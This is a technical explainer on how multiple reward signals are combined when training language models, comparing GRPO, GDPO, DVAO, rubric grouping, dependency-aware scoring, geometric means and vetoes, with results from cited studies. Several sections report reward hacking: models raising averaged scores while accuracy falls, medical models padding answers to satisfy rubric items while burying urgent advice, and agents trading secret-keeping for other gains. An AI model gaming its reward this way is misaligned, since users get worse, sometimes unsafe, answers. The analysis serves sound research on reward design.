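With equal weights, the method in *GDPO* gives zero advantages in an example where *GDPO* states that they would be non-zero. Two responses pass only the first reward and a third passes only the second, so all three totals are 1 and GRPO makes no update. The z-scores used by the *GDPO* method are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first reward and exactly the opposite on the second, so they also add up to zero for each response.

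The method also discards information that the total contains. With two responses, a z-score is always −1, 0 or +1, whether the responses' scores differ by 0.01 or by the whole scale. The sum therefore depends only on how many dimensions a response wins, and this kind of counting produced the circular rankings of the three pollutants.

### The tool-calling results

*GDPO* tested the method on tool calling, in which a language model asks another program to do something, such as look up the weather. One reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other compared the tool names and parameters with the correct ones and ran from −3 to 3. The researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for 100 steps with four responses per question, and repeated each experiment five times. These are the averages on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test:

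| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures with both models, although by less with the larger one. The model trained using GRPO without division failed to learn the format in all five runs, giving an average of 0%, even though this seemingly simpler solution also gives the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages (±0.5 and ±1).

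*GDPO* attributes this failure to unstable training. The reward scales suggest a more specific explanation. When the responses tie on correctness and differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation gives them full-sized advantages. Without that division, the advantages are small, because format spans only 1 point while correctness spans 6. The groups from which the model could learn the format would then have had little effect compared with the others.

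The unequal spans also limit what we can conclude from the comparison with GRPO. Min-max normalisation would have made format count six times as much relative to correctness, but the researchers didn't test GRPO with rewards normalised this way. Their results show that separate z-scores can beat a sum of raw scores, but leave open whether they beat the average of normalised ones.

### What z-scores do to the trade-offs

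Normalising each reward within its group makes the original min-max end points irrelevant. If a developer doubles a dimension's span, the differences between its min-max scores halve, but so does their standard deviation, so the z-scores stay the same. A weight applied before the group normalisation also cancels, which is why GDPO applies weights afterwards.

The trade-off rate now depends on the group's standard deviations instead of the spans:

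$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{w_j / \sigma_j}{w_k / \sigma_k}$$

Suppose again that helpfulness and factual errors have equal weights. On one prompt, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for helpfulness and 1 for the number of errors, so one point of helpfulness offsets two errors. On another prompt, some replies contain many more errors than others, and the standard deviation for errors is 5. If the standard deviation for helpfulness is still 0.5, one point offsets ten errors. Each error therefore counts least on the prompts where replies differ most in accuracy.

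A point of helpfulness can be worth two errors on one prompt and ten on another, though nobody chose those rates. Giving every dimension equal influence is also a value judgement, just as equal weights are, and nobody chose that either. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this problem when objectives differ in importance, as safety and style do, and when rewards differ in reliability. They suggest adding weights but leave open how to choose them.

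Small differences cause a further problem. Suppose four responses pass different shares of a set of tests, and a judge rates them about equally polite. The fourth column shows GRPO's advantages for the average of the normalised scores, and the last column shows the sum of the separate z-scores.

| Response | Tests passed | Politeness (0 to 10) | GRPO on the average | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
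| A | 20% | 9.0 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| B | 40% | 9.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| C | 60% | 9.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| D | 80% | 8.9 | +1.3 | −0.1 |

With separate z-scores, the response that passes 40% of the tests gets the largest advantage, and the best response gets a slightly negative one. The cause is a politeness gap of 0.2 points, which might disappear if the judge scored the responses again. The number that developers add to the divisor, 0.0001 in MO-GRPO's code, is far too small to prevent this. A developer could instead have the judge score some responses twice and ignore a dimension in any group where its spread is no larger than the typical difference between the judge's two scores for the same response.

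Separate z-scores can also reduce noise if the noisiest reward has the largest spread. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a simple task with 50 options. Three rewards carried the same information about which option was best, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also included a term that made it conflict with the first. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward and learned the other two slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. Z-scores therefore help when a small spread means that a score is precise, but not when it means that the responses hardly differ.

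When pass-or-fail criteria are converted to z-scores separately, the influence of each depends on how many responses pass it. If a share *p* of the group passes, the z-scores for passing and failing are 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) apart. This gap is 2 when half the group passes and about 4.1 when 15 of 16 do. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct and all but one have the right format. If the badly formatted response is correct, its z-scores are +1 and −3.87, which add up to −2.87. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 and +0.26, for a total of −0.74. The two responses have the same plain average, but adding separate z-scores ranks the wrong answer well above the badly formatted correct one.

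Z-scoring gives rewards equal influence on the sum only when there are two rewards or when all the rewards are equally correlated with each other. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence. Z-scoring therefore does not prevent double counting. If two of three dimensions have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both, their effective weights after z-scoring are 39%, 39% and 22%.

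### Changing only the size of the update

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, propose making the weights depend on the standard deviations. They first compute a z-score for each reward, as GDPO does, but then multiply it by the reward's nominal weight and by its standard deviation within the group. They divide the result by the sum of these products:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

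DVAO multiplies each reward's z-score by that reward's standard deviation, which cancels the division that produced the z-score. The numerator is therefore the ordinary weighted reward minus the group's mean. Within a group, DVAO has the same trade-off rates and effective weights as plain GRPO, and only the divisor differs, although its paper presents the method as a way to give more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, using the correlations between the rewards.

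DVAO's divisor equals GRPO's when the rewards are perfectly positively correlated and is larger otherwise, so the updates become smaller when the dimensions conflict. For two rewards with equal weighted standard deviations, DVAO's advantages are 71% of GRPO's if the rewards are uncorrelated and 32% if their correlation is −0.8.

The table compares the size of each response's advantage under the three approaches, for groups of two responses with two equally weighted rewards. The GDPO values are calculated before its third step.

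| Scores of the two responses | GRPO | Separate z-scores | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.91) | 1 | 0 | 0.006 |

DVAO solves the problem in the last row, where GRPO turns a negligible difference into a full update, but not the problem in *GDPO*'s example. It also wouldn't stop readability from dominating accuracy in the translation experiment, because readability would keep its larger effective weight.

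Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They sampled 16 responses per problem and trained for 500 steps. These are the averages over five sets of test problems:

| Method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Within limit | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
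| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO, average of both rewards | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate z-scores | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

DVAO beat the plain average on both measures and with both models. It also improved tool-calling accuracy over the plain average, from 51.0% to 56.7% with one model and from 58.4% to 63.0% with another. Since the trade-offs within each group were the same, the gains must come from how strongly each group affected training. Some of the improvement might be due to smaller updates. Running plain GRPO with a lower learning rate would have tested this.

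All the rewards in these tests ranged from 0 to 1, so the tests provide the comparison missing from *GDPO*. Separate z-scores had no consistent advantage over the average of normalised scores. The two methods performed almost equally on mathematics. On tool calling, accuracy with separate z-scores was 2.5 points higher for the smaller model but 14.1 points lower for the larger one.

GDPO's low accuracy on mathematics is harder to explain. Models trained with it ended well below the untrained models. Those trained with separate z-scores but without GDPO's third step, normalisation over the batch, did not, so that step seems to be responsible. But *GDPO* introduced the step to make training more stable, and its own mathematics tests, on models that had already learned to reason at length, show no collapse. Jiang and colleagues give no explanation and report only one trained model per method,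 so the failure could come from their settings or implementation. They also caution that DVAO may favour a reward whose large spread is only noise, that very small groups give unreliable standard deviations, and that they tested only two rewards at a time.

### Separate normalisation in use

Other developers have converted each reward to z-scores separately because their rewards have different scales, and they still had to choose weights. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to play film characters who react to on-screen events. The training used four rewards: correct format, similarity to the original line, agreement between the model's description and the video, and how much the model's reasoning helped to predict the original line. Each was converted to z-scores within the group, and the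 weights were 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8.

A language-model judge gave the result an average of 73.1 out of 100. With equal weights, the scores hardly changed, but the researchers suspect that the reward for useful reasoning then began to dominate. When they also raised the weight for similarity from 1 to 1.2, the average fell to 70.3, close to the model's 69.8 before reinforcement learning. This is a large drop for such a small change, but chance may explain some of it, because the main results come from a single run.

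*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, reports four attempts to normalise rewards separately. None did better than a single combined reward in which the secondary rewards depended on correctness. The collection's explanation is that normalising every reward removes the priority of correctness, which agrees with the example of the badly formatted correct answer. But one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so the method may not have caused all of the failures.

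*ABot-OCR Technical Report* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines separate normalisation with an explicit priority for text accuracy. The model turns images of pages into formatted text, and its four rewards cover the accuracy of the text, the formulas, the tables and the overall structure. Training followed GDPO's three steps with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and gave the last three rewards only if text accuracy was at least 0.7. On a test of document transcription, the model scored 91.7 before reinforcement learning, 92.1 with ordinary GRPO and 93.3 with the full method. The full method also changed the mix of training tasks, so separate normalisation may account for only part of the gain.

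## How a good average hides a bad score

Plain GRPO gives two responses to the same prompt the same advantage if their average scores are equal, even if one is decent on every dimension and the other is excellent on most and terrible on one. People who compare models by their average scores can miss the same difference.

### Two models with one average

The closest pair in the test with redrawn weights was the two models that Yu and colleagues trained on knowledge only and on relationship only. Behind their averages of 3.61 and 3.60 on SOTOPIA-hard are quite different scores:

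| Dimension | Trained on knowledge | Trained on relationship | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.06 | 4.92 | +1.14 |
| Relationship | 2.56 | 3.61 | −1.05 |
| Goal completion | 6.93 | 7.24 | −0.31 |
| Financial benefit | 0.75 | 0.59 | +0.16 |
| Social rules | −0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Believability | 8.99 | 8.96 | +0.03 |
| Secret-keeping | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The knowledge model collects more information, and the relationship model builds a better relationship with the other character. Someone building an interviewer would probably want the knowledge model, and someone building a companion for lonely people would probably want the relationship model. Their normalised averages, 0.790 and 0.789, are too close to help either person choose.

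Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this "profile aliasing". In their example, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both get a total of 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics, with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. On three sets of test problems, the mean of the three scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4, while accuracy fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. Their own method shifts weight during training towards whichever scores lag behind. It gave a lower mean of 66.8 but an accuracy of 60.7%, so choosing between the two trained models by the mean would select the one that is much worse at mathematics.

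### What a leaked secret costs

The worst possible leak in SOTOPIA costs an agent ten points of secret-keeping, which is one seventh (0.143) of the full reward. Because a point counts the same on every dimension, the agent can make up for it by gaining ten raw points elsewhere. The two agents below get the same reward if their other scores are equal:

| Dimension | Keeps the secret | Reveals everything |
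|---|---|---|
| Secret-keeping | 0 | −10 |
| Goal completion | 5 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 |
| Relationship | 1 | 3 |

One more point of financial benefit would put the leaking agent ahead. The leak itself might bring some of these gains, for instance if the partner reveals more in return.

The behaviour-cloned model has plenty of room for such gains. On SOTOPIA-hard, its averages on the six other dimensions fall a combined 17.9 points short of the maximum, and gaining a little over half of those points would offset a complete leak.

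Yu and colleagues' best model shows a milder version of this trade. On the full set of tasks, training on the combined reward lowered secret-keeping by 0.52 points and social rules by 0.02, compared with behaviour cloning. Knowledge, goal completion, relationship and financial benefit rose by 3.30 points in total, so the seven-part average rose from 3.55 to 3.94. The training reward didn't include secret-keeping, but adding it with a weight of one seventh might not have helped, because the model that leaks more also has the higher seven-part average.

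### When one score should make up for another

Compensation means that a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, which is often what a developer wants. A reader may accept a slightly long explanation if it is very clear, and a reward that rejected every response with a weakness would reject good ones too. Compensation also limits the effect of a judge's mistakes, since an error of 0.2 on one of seven normalised scores changes the average by only about 0.03.

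Averaging the scores is a mistake when a failure causes harm that the other qualities can't undo. If a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's account details, a polite and quick reply is still unacceptable. Averaging is also a mistake when the other qualities have no value without the failed one, as with a detailed explanation of a wrong answer.

People may accept a minor loss on one dimension in exchange for a gain on another, but refuse a serious loss on that same dimension. For example, they might accept a hint about a surprise party in exchange for a warmer conversation, but not full disclosure of someone's medical history. A weighted sum trades secret-keeping for warmth at the same rate in both cases, so no weight on secret-keeping can allow the small trade and reliably rule out the large one.

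### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how compensation affects medical advice. It trains Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets.

The researchers then scored the models in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether a response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. Training the 4-billion-parameter model raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

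The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text. Two other language models compared the two models' answers without seeing any criteria and preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of pairs.

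The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra item and still earn a higher reward.

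Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. For a medical case, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is the weighted share of groups that count.

Grouping changes how much a single criterion adds to the score. Suppose three criteria have a weight of 10% each, and the model meets each of the other two half the time, independently. In a sum, meeting the third criterion always adds 10 points. In a group, it adds 30 points only when the other two are also met, which is 7.5 points on average. If the model meets each of the others only 10% of the time, the average gain falls to 0.3 points, so the model gains little from meeting the easy criteria in a group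 it otherwise fails.

The table gives the results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, sorted into groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
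| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference, while grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused some of the loss. But ProRubric still ended 17 points below the untrained model, which the researchers attribute to groups of criteria still compensating for one another. The last row of the table is evidence against this, because appropriateness was no higher with a single group, which has no other group to compensate for it. However, that model also had less to learn from, since in about two thirds of its groups of sampled responses, every response got the same reward. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from what the criteria reward or leave out.

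Reinforcement learning may also have been the wrong tool here. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers from the same collection gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of 35.1, compared with ProRubric's HealthBench score of 34.7. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on medical exam questions and a science test.

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often require only that a response mention something, which is easy to do, while science criteria tend to require a derivation.

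### Credit that depends on a failed criterion

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. A response shouldn't get credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. A sum counts such credits and penalties even when their conditions aren't met. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit propagation.

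Their method, GEAR, has a language model work out in advance which criteria depend on which. During training, a judge scores every criterion from 0 to 1, and GEAR discounts those whose conditions are in doubt. For a criterion with score *p* that depends on another with adjusted score *q*, the adjusted score is

$$p \times \big(q + (1 - q)\lambda\big)$$

where *λ* is the share of the credit that remains if the condition fails completely. The researchers set it to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 where the criterion applies only if the condition holds. If a criterion depends on several others, GEAR multiplies the discounts.

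Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for correct facts, and the dependency is strong. Its evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With a score of 0.9 for correct facts, it would have been about 0.83.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only how the scores were combined. They compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with a strict version that removes all credit when a condition fails. These are the averages over three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, with three runs per model:

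| Rule | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict gate did worse than the sum. If a judge scores a condition at 0.45 on one occasion and 0.55 on another, a strict gate with a cut-off of 0.5 removes the dependent credit the first time and keeps it the second. With a strong dependency, the share of that credit GEAR keeps changes only from 56% to 64%.

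A direct test of the problem used cases where a criterion scored well but its condition didn't. GEAR reduced the average unearned credit or penalty from 9.2% of the maximum positive score to 0.3%. When both the criterion and its condition were satisfied, GEAR kept only 27% of the score, compared with 19% for strict gates. On cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65% and strict gates kept 23%.

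A simpler fix achieved more than half of GEAR's gain. The researchers wrote each condition into the text of the dependent criterion ("if the response gives medical advice, …") and went back to a plain weighted sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR raised it to 73.3. The simpler fix may be enough for a developer with a short list of criteria.

The benchmark results have the same weakness as coverage in the medical study, because they come from lists of criteria similar to those used in training. A blind test with people is therefore more convincing. They compared 250 pairs of responses and preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well a response seemed to fit the criteria and weren't experts checking the facts. GEAR also can't supply a missing criterion. People checked 180 dependencies and found 92% of them valid,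 but the check didn't cover dependencies that the model had overlooked.

### Geometric mean and minimum

A developer can also limit compensation between all dimensions at once by replacing the average. Suppose one response has normalised scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.63 on all three:

| Rule | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.63, 0.63, 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.633 | 0.630 |
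| Geometric mean | 0.433 | 0.630 |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.630 |
| Average, but 0 if any score is below 0.3 | 0 | 0.630 |

The arithmetic mean slightly favours the uneven response, and every other rule clearly favours the even one.

The geometric mean depends on relative changes, so an increase of a given size raises it most when applied to the lowest score. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.433 to 0.545, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1 lifts it only to 0.448. Either change would raise the arithmetic mean by 0.033.

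*C-MORAL* (2026) uses the geometric mean to train language models that modify molecules to improve some properties while keeping others the same. It describes the geometric mean as a smooth approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose, since the geometric mean of 0.433 is far above the minimum of 0.1, and a molecule's other properties can still partly make up for a poor one.

The main drawback of the geometric mean is that it depends on where zero is set, which also caused the odd price of a year of life in the Human Development Index. With SOTOPIA's stated range, a leak that scores −2 becomes 0.8 and lowers the geometric mean of the seven scores by 3%. If the developer instead uses an observed range that runs from −2 to 0, the same leak becomes 0 and so does the reward. The reward also drops abruptly at the bottom of the stated range, where a score of −9 lowers it by 28% but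 a score of −10 reduces it to 0.

When one score is 0, the geometric mean stays at 0 however much the others improve. The minimum has this problem whatever the lowest score is. It gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) the same reward of 0.1, so a model that is weak on one dimension gets no signal to improve, or even maintain, the others.

The minimum also tends to be set by the noisiest judge. Suppose a response deserves 0.7 on each of seven dimensions, and all the judges are accurate except one, whose scores can be off by 0.2. If this judge gives 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.7. If it gives 0.5, the minimum drops to 0.5, while the average falls by only 0.03.

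Noise can reverse the order of two responses ranked by their minimum scores. Suppose one response deserves 0.7 on all seven dimensions, and another deserves 0.6 on one and 0.95 on the other six. Without noise, the first response has the higher minimum. But if every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first response's minimum averages about 0.56 and the second's about 0.60. The first response has the lower average because an unlucky error on any of its seven scores can lower its minimum, while the second's minimum usually depends on only one score.

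With pass-or-fail scores, the minimum, the geometric mean and the plain product all give a reward of 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies its rewards to get this all-or-nothing effect when training models to decide when and how to reason about images. The product beat the arithmetic mean by 3.3, 3.1 and 2.3 points on three benchmarks. Such a rule needs tasks on which the model sometimes passes every check, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and there are none if every response fails.

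### The log-sigmoid transformation

An earlier proposal still adds the scores but changes them first. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models trained on people's choices between two responses. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. If one response scores *x* more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is the sigmoid function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which rises from 0 to 1.

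For each dimension, the developer chooses a reference response that is just good enough. The combined reward is then

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference on that dimension. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. So if people's verdicts on the dimensions are independent for a given response, *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good enough on every dimension.

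In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two dimensions, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The original rewards, measured from the reference, add up to about 4.39 for both responses. The probability of being good enough on both dimensions is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the transformed sum is higher for the first.

The rule ranks responses in the same order as a geometric mean of the probabilities. It avoids the problem with zero, because a probability of zero means the same thing on every dimension. A one-point gain in the original score adds nearly one point to the reward when the score is far below the reference, and almost nothing when it is far above.

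The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference for each dimension. A low reference is easy to beat, so that dimension soon stops mattering and training concentrates on the others. The references therefore affect how much each dimension counts, as weights do in an average. Wang and colleagues mostly used percentiles of the starting model's own scores, and they write that their choices are probably not the best. Setting the reference to zero for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed.

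They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. A response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both scores. The transformed sum succeeded more often than the best weighted sum they found, whether the model had moved a little or a lot from its starting point. It also did better at picking the best of up to 191 responses from a model left unchanged. Because that comparison involves no training, it suggests that the rule for combining scores itself helped.

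*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference with an explicit threshold. Its main experiment doubles harmlessness scores below zero, replaces each harmlessness score *r* above zero with log(*r* + 1), and leaves helpfulness unchanged. Before the transformation, a response that scored 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness tied with one that scored 1 on both. Afterwards, their totals are 0 and 1.69.

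A language-model judge compared the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's answers in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Without the doubled penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering. The plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so a fairer comparison would be with a sum that gives harmlessness more weight.

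Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found a weakness in the log-sigmoid. They trained a small Google model with PPO on a single reward, so compensation between dimensions played no part, and compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Transformation | Wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
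| Min-max, with the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid without the logarithm | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, and the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a developer might drop the logarithm. But if the developer then adds the probabilities for several dimensions, a high score on one can again make up for a low score on another. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11 have the same sum as 0.55 and 0.55, but the chance of being good enough on both dimensions is 11% for the first pair and 30% for the second.

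A plain sigmoid can also flatten differences between good responses. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains models that generate video, found that sigmoid rewards bunched up near 0 or 1. Like Dr. GRPO, *SHIFT* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would have enlarged the small differences again, so the advantages became so small that training practically stopped. *SHIFT* fixed this by using the original scores and limiting the advantages instead.

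### Vetoes and gates

A veto removes reward when a response has a specified fault, and a gate determines whether a given reward or veto applies to a prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used vetoes and gates to train FLUX.2, a text-to-image model. Their three rewards measured how well an image matches people's general preferences, whether it contains what the prompt requested, and whether it avoids unrequested additions. They converted each reward to z-scores and added the three with equal weights.

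The reward for avoiding additions applied only to prompts that needed a strict reading. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style allows added flowers or a passer-by, but a request for a minimalist image doesn't. A language model sorted the prompts in advance, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 89.5% of 400 prompts. Restricting the reward to the strict prompts, rather than applying it to all of them, raised the share of wins over the original model from 60.5% to 64.2% with one preference model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with another.

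The researchers then examined 205 of the trained model's failures. The model often added unrequested garbled text, or produced photorealistic images when the prompt specified another style. The researchers built a detector for each fault. If a relevant detector finds its fault, the veto changes a positive preference score to 0 and leaves a negative one as it is. Images without the fault get no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

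| Use of the detectors | Wins, Arena preference model | Wins, PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as another reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto on all prompts | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Veto only where the fault matters | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did far better than adding the detectors as another reward, but no better than leaving the detectors out. It did change which comparisons the model won, with more wins for clean text and for including what the prompt requested. Averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers picked the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts they report results on, so small differences mean little.

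This veto also only partly prevents high scores from making up for a low one. Suppose an image has z-scores of 1.5 for preference, 1.0 for matching the prompt and 0.5 for avoiding additions, but contains garbled text. The veto lowers its total from 3.0 to 1.5, which could still be the highest in the group. A developer who considers a fault unacceptable would have to veto the whole reward, or treat the dimension as a constraint that every response must satisfy.

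A veto on a graded score also needs a threshold. If SOTOPIA's reward became 0 for any secret-keeping score below −5, a judge unsure whether to give −5 or −6 would be deciding the whole reward. High scores on other dimensions could still make up for any leak scored −5 or above, while more and less serious leaks below −5 would all get the same reward of 0. Soft discounts such as GEAR's avoid the sudden jump, but they still give some unearned credit.

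### Reporting the scores separately

A developer can keep the average for training and still record each score. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a guide to its training software, shows how to do this for a model that looks up the weather with a tool. The scoring program returns the total and three separate scores, for a correct call, valid arguments and the right format. In the guide's example, the mean total is 2.6 out of 3, and the separate means are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. The total alone wouldn't show that the arguments are always valid and that the problems are in the calls and the format. The guide warns that the software calculates a mean only for scores at the top level of its output, so a developer who stores them only inside a nested list won't see them in the results.

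Reporting a separate mean for each score still doesn't show whether the same responses fail both checks. Means of 0.8 for correctness and format could come from one response in five failing both, or from almost two in five failing one of them. Recording how many responses pass every check helps distinguish these cases.

The developer should also monitor some criteria that aren't part of the reward. In the medical study, the damage showed up only in the doctors' criteria. In a repeat of that training, the appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, early enough that someone watching the score could have stopped the run.

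For rare but serious failures, a count is more useful than a mean. Yu and colleagues report an average secret-keeping score of −0.61 for their best model on the full set of tasks. That average could come from one-point leaks in 61% of conversations or from complete leaks in about 6%. Counting the conversations that score below −5 would distinguish the two cases.

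## Which trade-offs a weighted average can reach

Some behaviours can't be reached with any set of weights. If a trained model gives away too many secrets, raising the weight on secret-keeping and training again will work only if some set of weights leads to the behaviour the developer wants.

### The Pareto frontier

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates, so improving on one of them in any dimension means doing worse in another. Of the two SOTOPIA models with nearly equal averages, one was better at gathering knowledge and the other at building relationships, so neither dominates the other.

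Maximising an average with positive weights always leads to a point on the frontier, because any outcome that dominated it would have a higher average. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one option scores 0.8 and 0.2 and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. If the first dimension gets all the weight, the two options tie, although the second is better.

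Training on a weighted average produces one point on the frontier and reveals very little about the others. Suppose a model trained with equal weights scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for brevity. If the frontier is smooth there, its slope matches the weights, so giving up 0.01 of helpfulness would gain about 0.01 of brevity. But the developer can't tell whether giving up 0.1 would gain 0.09 or only 0.02.

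Training again with different weights can find more points on the frontier, but evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced points, as Das and Dennis (1997) show in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Suppose the best attainable brevity for a helpfulness of *x* is 1 − 0.9*x* − 0.1*x*², which is almost a straight line. A developer tries eleven weights for helpfulness, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Five runs end at a helpfulness of 0, five end at 1, and only the run with equal weights ends in between, at 0.5. Reaching any other point between the two ends requires a weight between 47.4% and 52.4%.

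### A compromise that no weights select

On a frontier that curves inwards, some points are out of reach for any weights. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with these scores for detail and simplicity:

- The detailed response scores (1, 0).
- The simple response scores (0, 1).
- The balanced response scores (0.45, 0.45).

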